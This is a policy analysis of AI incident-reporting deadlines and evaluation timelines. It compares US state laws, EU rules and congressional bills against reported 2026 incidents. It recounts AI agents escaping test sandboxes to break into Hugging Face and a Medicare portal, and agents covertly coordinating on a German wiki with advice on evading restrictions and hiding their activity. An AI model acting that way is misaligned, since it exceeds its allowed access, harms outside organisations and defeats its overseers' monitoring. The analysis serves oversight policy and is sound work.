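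A short reporting deadline is of little use if a company can delay its start. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. If those facts come only from an investigation, a company that investigates slowly can report later without breaking the law, and one that never investigates may never have to report.

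Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Reportable events could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. They accept that a wider duty to report must be less burdensome, so most reports could follow a relaxed timetable, with only the most severe incidents needing a rapid response. If a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, the company could send a simple notice first. They also want regulators to have the power to revise the list of reportable events and to investigate.

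This would catch more events, but "unexpected" and "likely to change understanding" are no easier to apply than "deceptive". A company could say that it had expected the behaviour. A deadline would work better with a list of events that a junior employee could recognise, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its test environment or someone copying model weights without permission. Regulators could then update the list using the power that Arnold and Llerena propose.

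There is a reasonable case for keeping definitions narrow. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty creates more work for both companies and authorities, especially if someone has to review each report by hand. The number of reports could be large. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If every developer reported every such case to a small state office, the office could easily overlook an important one.

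Narrow definitions also make it clearer to companies when they risk a penalty, and they leave fewer sensitive reports to steal. A wide reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for problems, since it has to report what it finds. Arnold and Llerena recognise this risk and suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by failing to check.

These arguments are stronger against long reports than short ones. The state forms require little more than a date and a paragraph, a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The arguments about volume and certainty justify a specific list, but they don't justify making a theft of weights reportable only after someone is injured. The state definition leaves out serious events that are easy to recognise, yet includes a kind of deception that is hard to prove.

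### Reporting in stages

Older European laws address the shortage of early information by splitting the report into parts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It can supply the details in phases. If it notifies the authority after 72 hours, it must explain the delay.

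The GDPR also treats uncertainty differently from the state AI laws. It requires an organisation to report a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, so an organisation that knows data has leaked but not how much harm will follow normally has to report. In Illinois, a frontier developer in the same position does not have to report until it has reason to believe that the event meets the whole definition.

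This broad reporting duty is burdensome. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting it to breaches likely to cause a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Lawmakers who start with a broad trigger can expect similar pressure to narrow it.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, has more stages. If a company becomes aware of a significant incident at 9:00 on 10 March, the timetable is as follows:

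1. By 9:00 on 11 March, it sends an early warning, which includes whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. By 9:00 on 13 March, it sends a notification with a first assessment of how severe the incident is.
3. Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final one later.

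An incident is significant under NIS2 if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or considerable damage, so companies don't have to wait for damage before reporting. The authorities must respond, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning. Under the directive, notifying them does not in itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason to delay reporting.

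The EU's code for general-purpose AI follows the same pattern, with more time between reports. After the first report, a signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company has some influence over when an incident counts as resolved, but it must keep sending updates until then. OpenAI's own framework sets no fixed date for its larger investigations.

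The three states require only an initial report, which a developer "may" amend if it learns more. A developer could therefore comply by sending two vague sentences within 72 hours, as long as they covered the required points, and never following up. Short deadlines make this more likely, because less information is available after three days than after fifteen. New York could partly fix this, because its new office can consider adding requirements for information after an incident. If the office required a second report after, say, 30 days, the state would have a two-stage system without a new statute.

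### Proposed laws

A bill in the US Congress would require AI developers to report several kinds of event even if they caused no harm. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. According to his announcement, published in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have seven days after discovering an event to report it, and would file supplementary reports later. Reportable events would include theft of model weights, attempts by a model to resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. The department would have 48 hours to notify leaders in Congress of the most serious incidents.

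The bill may also have a much stronger penalty than the state laws. According to *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site PolicyRisk, the maximum is $2 million per violation, and each further day counts as a separate offence. On those terms, the maximum penalty would rise with each day of delay, reaching $20 million for a report ten days late.

The bill's prospects look poor. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action that summer after the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

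The FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill introduced on 23 July 2026, has had more attention. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill's sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours, and that three of the four triggers for reporting require no harm. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Transformer reported on 4 December that the bill was not yet law, and that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

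A federal law could still replace state reporting in practice. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with a federal reporting rule if it is substantially equivalent to the state's own rule or stricter. Moran's seven-day deadline would be stricter than California's fifteen days but hard to call equivalent to New York's 72 hours. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. Companies might have to keep filing separate state reports unless Congress chose the 72-hour limit.

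Most other countries require less. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Most duties to report incidents used channels set up for other purposes. Australia has a non-binding recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, but a recent incident gives it a reason to go further. According to Information Age, its government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

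## Would the deadlines have worked in the incidents of 2026?

A reporting deadline would clearly have sped up disclosure in only one of OpenAI's three best-known incidents of 2026. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia that an AI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal, so a limit of 72 hours or 15 days would have brought the warning forward by weeks. When its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI told the company on the day it linked the break-in to them, but the break-in was already over. In the third incident, agents took over a German wiki, and it is doubtful that any existing deadline covered this.

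| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | May and June | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Unclear | OpenAI |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | Undisclosed, but weeks before 4 September | By 12 August |
| Whom OpenAI notified | Hugging Face on 20 July; the EU's AI Office that month | The European Commission, on an undisclosed date | Services Australia, on 10 September |
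| When it became public | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 4 September | 24 September |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes several warnings that came before the break-in:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that the test could continue.
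- **5 July:** After an internal system failed, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents in the tests reached the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.
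- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

If the deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have met them comfortably. A 72-hour limit would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. The law firm HSF Kramer expected such prompt publication to become a benchmark for later incidents. It relied on what the two companies had published by 23 July, before OpenAI's technical report described the earlier alerts.

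In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That claim is consistent with the alert of 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

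A report due 72 hours after the break-in on 11 July would hardly have helped, because the deadline would have fallen on 14 July, a day after the agents had finished. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been more useful, since it would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. But at that point the agents had not harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and the staff who looked into the alert did not think it serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

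### The Medicare statistics portal

Most of the Medicare dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old tests and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

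Some reports date the access to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, an Associated Press story, gives 18 July. That is probably a mistake, because the tabled documents and most other reports put the access in June.

The table applies the two main American time limits to these dates, counting in whole days.

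| Clock starts | 72 hours ends | 15 days ends | How late the email was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the access | 15 August | 27 August | 26 days or 14 days |
| 19 June, when the access happened | 22 June | 4 July | 80 days or 68 days |

This comparison is hypothetical and does not show that any of these laws applied. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and California's law covers few events in which nobody is hurt. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. A report under one of the American laws would have gone to a US state office, so Services Australia would still have needed its own notice.

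OpenAI knew about the access by 12 August at the latest. If an engineer spotted it a week before that, both deadlines in the first row would also fall a week earlier. The Australian dates are public only because a senator asked for the documents.

OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected organisations. He said OpenAI had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

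Kwon's first reason has some merit, because a vague warning can make an agency search for a problem that does not exist, and OpenAI was checking an enormous number of old runs. But the email of 10 September mostly described what the agent had been able to do on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Two sentences naming the portal and the date would have let Services Australia start checking in August.

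OpenAI also had a chance to raise the matter in person. HeadTopics reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the access by then.

The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI could find, no patient records. Still, the portal had a weakness that somebody else could have used, and OpenAI knew about it for at least four weeks before telling the people who could fix it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours, down from two and a half years before AI. If he is even roughly right, 72 hours is too long to wait before warning the owner of a vulnerable system.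 A company may reasonably take that long to report to a regulator, but it should tell the owner as soon as it knows there is a weakness.

### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI's delay was not the only one. The company sent its message at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The tabled documents show what happened next:

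- **11 September, 2.12pm:** The cybersecurity team found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **14 September:** After the weekend, the team began testing whether the weakness was real. The agency's head of information security gave other technology executives an early warning.
- **15 September:** The team confirmed the weakness.
- **Nine days after the email:** The news had reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

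Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the access on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access and at least 29 more to report it. Another nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard, and five more before the public did. A deadline running from discovery would have covered only the time between OpenAI's discovery and its report.

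Like OpenAI, Services Australia waited to confirm the facts before passing on the news. The agency had a better excuse, since a public inbox can attract mistaken or malicious tips, and its staff had begun work on a fix by 14 September. The people who most needed the email therefore had it within two days. But the same OpenAI review had also found activity on several other Australian government sites, and one agency could not tell whether those were safe. Finding out was the national coordinator's job, and the coordinator had still not been told.

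A deadline for the recipient would have fixed most of this. Suppose Australia had published one address for AI incidents, staffed it day and night, and required the staff to acknowledge each report within four hours and pass it to the national coordinator within 24 hours. OpenAI's email would have reached the coordinator by 2.42am on 11 September, before anyone at Services Australia opened it. The acknowledgement would also help the sender, because a company that heard nothing within four hours would know to phone.

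A named contact also makes it clear whether the company has met its own deadline. Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, but without an official channel there was no rule about where to send the email. If there were an official channel, a message to a general inbox would not count as a report, and a company that used the right address could not be blamed for what the government did afterwards.

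Australia now seems likely to adopt some of this. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. National AI standards due by the end of 2026 will require a proper way to give notice, according to HeadTopics, and companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The government has not settled how long companies will have to report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings, and that Services Australia helped carry out the review. Outsiders therefore can't check what the review concluded about the agency's own delay.

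### The German wiki

*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, in May and June 2026, using it to leave messages for one another. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

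OpenAI officials had known for weeks by then, according to Reuters' sources cited in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did not say when it found out. It is also unclear how it found out, since *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) found that no monitoring system had caught the activity.

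OpenAI disclosed one event and not the other largely because it classified them differently. It handled the Hugging Face incident through its normal process for security incidents, SiliconANGLE reports, but treated the wiki incident as misalignment. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. That was true, but OpenAI could still have published a short account, as it did once Reuters had the story.

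Four people told Reuters that OpenAI investigators who wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

The wiki case may be closer than the other two to the deception category in California's law, because the agents' messages included advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. Incident reports under the law are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

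### What OpenAI filed with the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face and wiki incidents to the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company.

OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype it never intended to release. If the exemption is read broadly, the Act would not apply to that model. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part, and OpenAI did not describe it as internal-only. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped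 negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

He has a point about deadlines, because a company has to decide within days whether it has to report an incident, and an official's ruling months later comes too late to help. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its test environment. Uuk's reading seems better, since the danger to Hugging Face was the same whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model.

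Even if the Act applies, the incident has to be serious. HSF Kramer points out that this depends on the consequences, some of which were still under investigation when it wrote. The attack on Hugging Face could qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. The wiki incident is harder to classify as serious because the wiki was open to public editing, the agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm.

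OpenAI filed a report about the wiki anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed this in September but would not say when the report arrived. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the company was reporting under. OpenAI may have thought the law required the report, or it may have filed as a precaution once the story was public.

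Without the dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the report was late. Suppose the code's 15-day limit for serious harm applied. If OpenAI learned of the wiki on 7 August, the report was due on 22 August, two weeks before the story broke. If it learned on 21 August, the report was due on 5 September, the day it confirmed the incident. The Commission presumably knows when it received the report and could publish that date without revealing anything an attacker could use.

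### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and reported on 30 July, nine days after the announcement, that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that the models had been told they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them live internet access.

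Nine days is much quicker than the weeks OpenAI spent on the Medicare case, but the comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should. The nine days began only when a rival's bad news gave Anthropic a reason to search, so they exclude the time the three break-ins had already gone unnoticed. OpenAI was also searching far more material. Its review covered "billions" of runs, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on it.

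The comparison does show that a company can search a large set of old tests and publish the results in under two weeks. Neither company started its search to meet a legal deadline. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders, or had kept quiet about them, both reviews might have started much later. Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare break-in might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

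### When nobody looks

A deadline that runs from discovery cannot help if the company never discovers the incident. If the clock had started at the event instead, both Medicare deadlines would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. A company that found an old incident would then have a reason to hide it, because reporting it would mean admitting that it had missed the deadline weeks earlier.

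A separate deadline for reviewing test records would work better. Suppose a law required companies to review the records of any test with internet access within 30 days, and to report what they found within 72 hours. The review of the Medicare test would have been due by 19 July and the report by 22 July, 50 days before OpenAI's email. A company would be in breach if it did not search on time, even if no incident had taken place, but not if it searched on time and found nothing.

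OpenAI says that hindsight made it better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so a review in early July might have missed the Medicare case. A law that required a close reading of every run could also be expensive to follow. A regulator could start by requiring close readings only for tests that touch outside systems, as the one behind the Medicare case did, and let companies sample the rest.

### When nobody classifies the event as reportable

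In the other kind of failure, somebody sees the event but nobody classifies it as a reportable incident. This happened with the alert of 27 June and with the wiki. The technical report adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why it mattered that agents were leaving messages for one another. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have changed none of this, because the company believed it had nothing to report.

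A list of plain events to report would help more. If companies had to report any agent that reached the internet without permission, the clock would have started with what the internal team saw around 26 May, and a report would have been due by about 29 May. That was three weeks before the Medicare break-in and six weeks before the one at Hugging Face. The list would need careful wording, though. The Medicare agent was doing research online and was allowed to visit the portal, so that rule would not have covered it. To cover that case, the list would have to include any agent getting into files or systems it had no permission to use.

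Rules could also require companies to record each alert they decide not to report, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever decided. An outside evaluator could then check a sample. Such a record would have shown by the end of June that OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing an internal system and had let the test continue.

Even a report in May might not have prevented the later break-ins. OpenAI already had the information and kept testing. A government office with the same information would have needed the expertise to see the danger and the power to make the company stop.

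## Can a safety evaluation be put on a deadline?

Parts of a safety evaluation can have a firm deadline. A law can set a date for a developer to give outsiders access to a model, publish the results or fix a defect, and a record will show whether the developer met it. It is harder to set a deadline for the testing itself, because an evaluator who runs out of time can test less and still submit a report on time. American state laws mostly set deadlines for publication. None of them guarantees outside evaluators a minimum amount of time with a model before its release.

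### Access, testing, publication and repair

A demand for "an evaluation by 1 March" covers four duties, which different parties owe to different people.

| Duty | Who owes it | Whom it protects | How it can slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give access | The developer | The evaluator, who needs time to test | The developer hands over a weaker version, or half the documents |
| Finish the tests | The evaluator | The developer, which is waiting, and the public, which needs a sound answer | The evaluator stops early, or keeps asking for more time |
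| Publish the results | The developer or the evaluator | Customers, researchers and the public | The two sides argue for weeks over redactions |
| Fix defects | The developer | Anyone the defect could harm | The developer denies that there is a defect |

If a developer gives access ten days late and the evaluator's deadline stays the same, the evaluator loses ten days of testing. The evaluator's time limit should therefore start running when the evaluator confirms that it has everything it needs, and pause whenever it is waiting for the developer to answer a question.

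Software security already has a working deadline for repairs. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if there is no fix. No regulator is involved, and the maker cannot stop publication. The method would have to be adapted for AI, because publishing the exact prompts that make a model explain how to grow a pathogen would help people who want to do harm. A public notice could instead state that a serious defect remains unfixed, without explaining how to exploit it. Retraining a model may also take longer than 90 days, but a developer can usually contain a defect sooner by switching off a feature or withdrawing the model.

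### A ceiling for the evaluator and a floor before release

A maximum time for testing protects the developer from a slow evaluator, while a minimum time before release protects the public from a hasty one. They are easy to confuse because both are set in days, but shortening the maximum helps the developer launch sooner, whereas shortening the minimum leaves the evaluator less time to find problems.

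The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for "up to" 30 days, which sets a maximum but no minimum. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The 30 days come before a model goes to other "trusted partners" chosen for early access, which can be well before its public release.

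David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, called the cut from 90 days to "up to 30 days" "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. That is good for the companies, but a test that never delays a release has to fit into whatever time the launch plan leaves. A developer that gave the government access to its model three days before sending it to partners would still be within the 30-day limit.

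Short tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that after a relatively short test of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, METR expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance. A hurried test is therefore more likely to make a dangerous model look harmless than the reverse.

A law can set both limits. Count the days from full access, and let f be the minimum before release, c the maximum for the evaluator, and E the number of days the evaluator actually takes. If the results are acceptable, the earliest day of release is:

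max(f, min(E, c))

Suppose f is 20 and c is 45. If the evaluator finishes on day 10, the developer must still wait until day 20 to release, so it gains nothing by pressing for an answer before then. If the evaluator finishes on day 30, the developer can release that day. If the evaluator has not finished by day 45, whatever consequence the law sets for lateness takes effect. These numbers are only illustrative, and a sensible minimum would be longer for a new generation of model than for a small update.

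The two limits don't settle which version of the model to test. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development) since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. This gives testers more time, but the company may change the model before releasing it. The federal government has reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time for testing. A better approach would be to test a checkpoint for several weeks, then the final version for a few days to see whether anything important has changed.

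Dario Amodei's outline for legislation includes a longer minimum, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The wait is useful only if somebody tests the model during it, so the law should also require the company to give evaluators access from the first day.

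### The dates that apply now

#### The federal window

The Trump administration finished the details of its voluntary scheme in August 2026 but does not plan to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the scheme covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. It cites a source familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined either term. The scheme appears not to cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap is odd because a developer can restrict a closed model after a bad result but cannot recall weights it has published.

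A classified test helps decide which models the scheme covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test, but outsiders also cannot tell whether a given model should have been reviewed, let alone whether the review finished on time.

The order rules out any mandatory licence, but events that June made the scheme look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank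 Center for American Progress, argues that these events prove the scheme is voluntary in name only.

Clearance came 12 days after the preview, well within 30. But no published rule determined whether OpenAI could launch if officials did not respond. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statutory framework.

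#### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer can meet the deadline with a complete report stating that none were involved.

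Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must do this every three months unless they choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell the state in writing. A company could argue that once a year is reasonable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims, and concludes that California still has to strengthen the evaluation and assessment this approach would require.

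Illinois will go further on 1 January 2028, when large developers must start hiring an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days to comply. Developers have 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state, according to the National Law Review.

The 30 days start only when the company "receives" the audit report, so a company and its auditor could delay the start until November by passing drafts back and forth. A fixed end date for each audit year would prevent this. The audit also examines whether the company has complied with the Act and has sound internal controls, so it can be thorough without anyone testing a model, and a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

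#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to give the AI Office a model report, covering the risks they assessed and the safeguards they chose, by the time they put a model on the market. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim one without delay and the AI Office accepts that they are acting in good faith. The public can already be using the model during that time. Still, allowing a short first report is better than making staff either miss the deadline or rush the full report.

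The code also expects repeated assessments. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has a company carry out a full assessment before release and at least every six months for its most capable models. It adds lighter tests during development, for example each time the effective computing power used for training doubles. The company can skip a six-monthly assessment if a more capable model is less than a month from release. A company whose launch was repeatedly delayed by three weeks could use this exception several times in a row, so it should be available only once.

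#### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator with a deadline can still lose control of when the public learns the result. METR set unusually clear terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies. It sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, without asking for their approval. But any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, and companies could remove non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only when it judged the missing text very important to its conclusions about risk.

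Companies have since offered more access. Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had this access, and that the company could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), its four assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

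Companies have fair reasons to ask for a delay, such as a weakness they have not yet fixed. A good contract would limit the delay to a set number of days and require the evaluator to publish a one-line notice that a report exists. The notice would prevent the company from hiding that it had delayed the details.

#### Bills in Congress

Several bills would make testing a condition of release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations would do the testing. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, extendable once by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that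 the bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal focuses more on access. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and those that broke the rules would face daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Daily fines suit this duty because the developer alone controls when it hands the material over. Imposing them on an evaluator would be risky, because the evaluator could stop the fines by cutting the tests short.

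### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The closest evidence on timed safety reviews comes from drug regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the FDA works to target dates. The original targets were six months for priority drugs and twelve for others. The FDA can meet a target without approving the drug, either by refusing it or by asking for more data.

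In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before these deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
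| A new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of a withdrawal were 5.5 times as high, which is slightly different from a withdrawal being 5.5 times as likely. If 2 in every 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the odds would be 2 to 98, and multiplying them by 5.5 would give a rate of about 10 in 100 for drugs approved just before a deadline. The bottom of the confidence interval would give fewer than 3 in 100 and the top about 36. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the study's estimate of the effect is imprecise.

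Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA disputed the finding in the same journal that year. They challenged the study's data and reported no statistically significant link in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut into discussion late in a review.

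The deadline may not have caused all of these problems. Reviewers probably settle easy cases early and argue over difficult ones until the last week, so drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier from the start. Earlier approval also helps patients who need the drug. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the Act saved more years of life than were lost to drugs later withdrawn, even using an upper estimate of the losses. Together, the studies give reason to worry about the final weeks of a timed review, but not to abandon deadlines.

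AI evaluators may be more exposed to this problem than the FDA. A drug company must submit results from clinical trials, which often take years, and the FDA's deadline covers only reviewing those results. In a 30-day review of an AI model, the evaluator may have to run the experiments too. The FDA's deadlines also came with fees that paid for more reviewers. If Congress gave an AI office a deadline without the staff to meet it, the office would have little choice but to test less.

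*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, 2008) argues that a deadline affects how an agency decides as well as when, because an agency short of time can cut consultation or take staff from work that has no deadline. If an AI office had 30 days to evaluate each new release but no deadline for investigating incidents, its incident work would probably suffer whenever two companies launched in the same month.

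### When time runs out

A deadline for an evaluator needs a rule for what happens if the evaluation isn't finished in time. The table compares four such rules, using the example in which the evaluator had 45 days.

| Rule | On day 46 | Who can gain from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | The developer may release the model | The developer | Nobody has finished testing a model the public can use |
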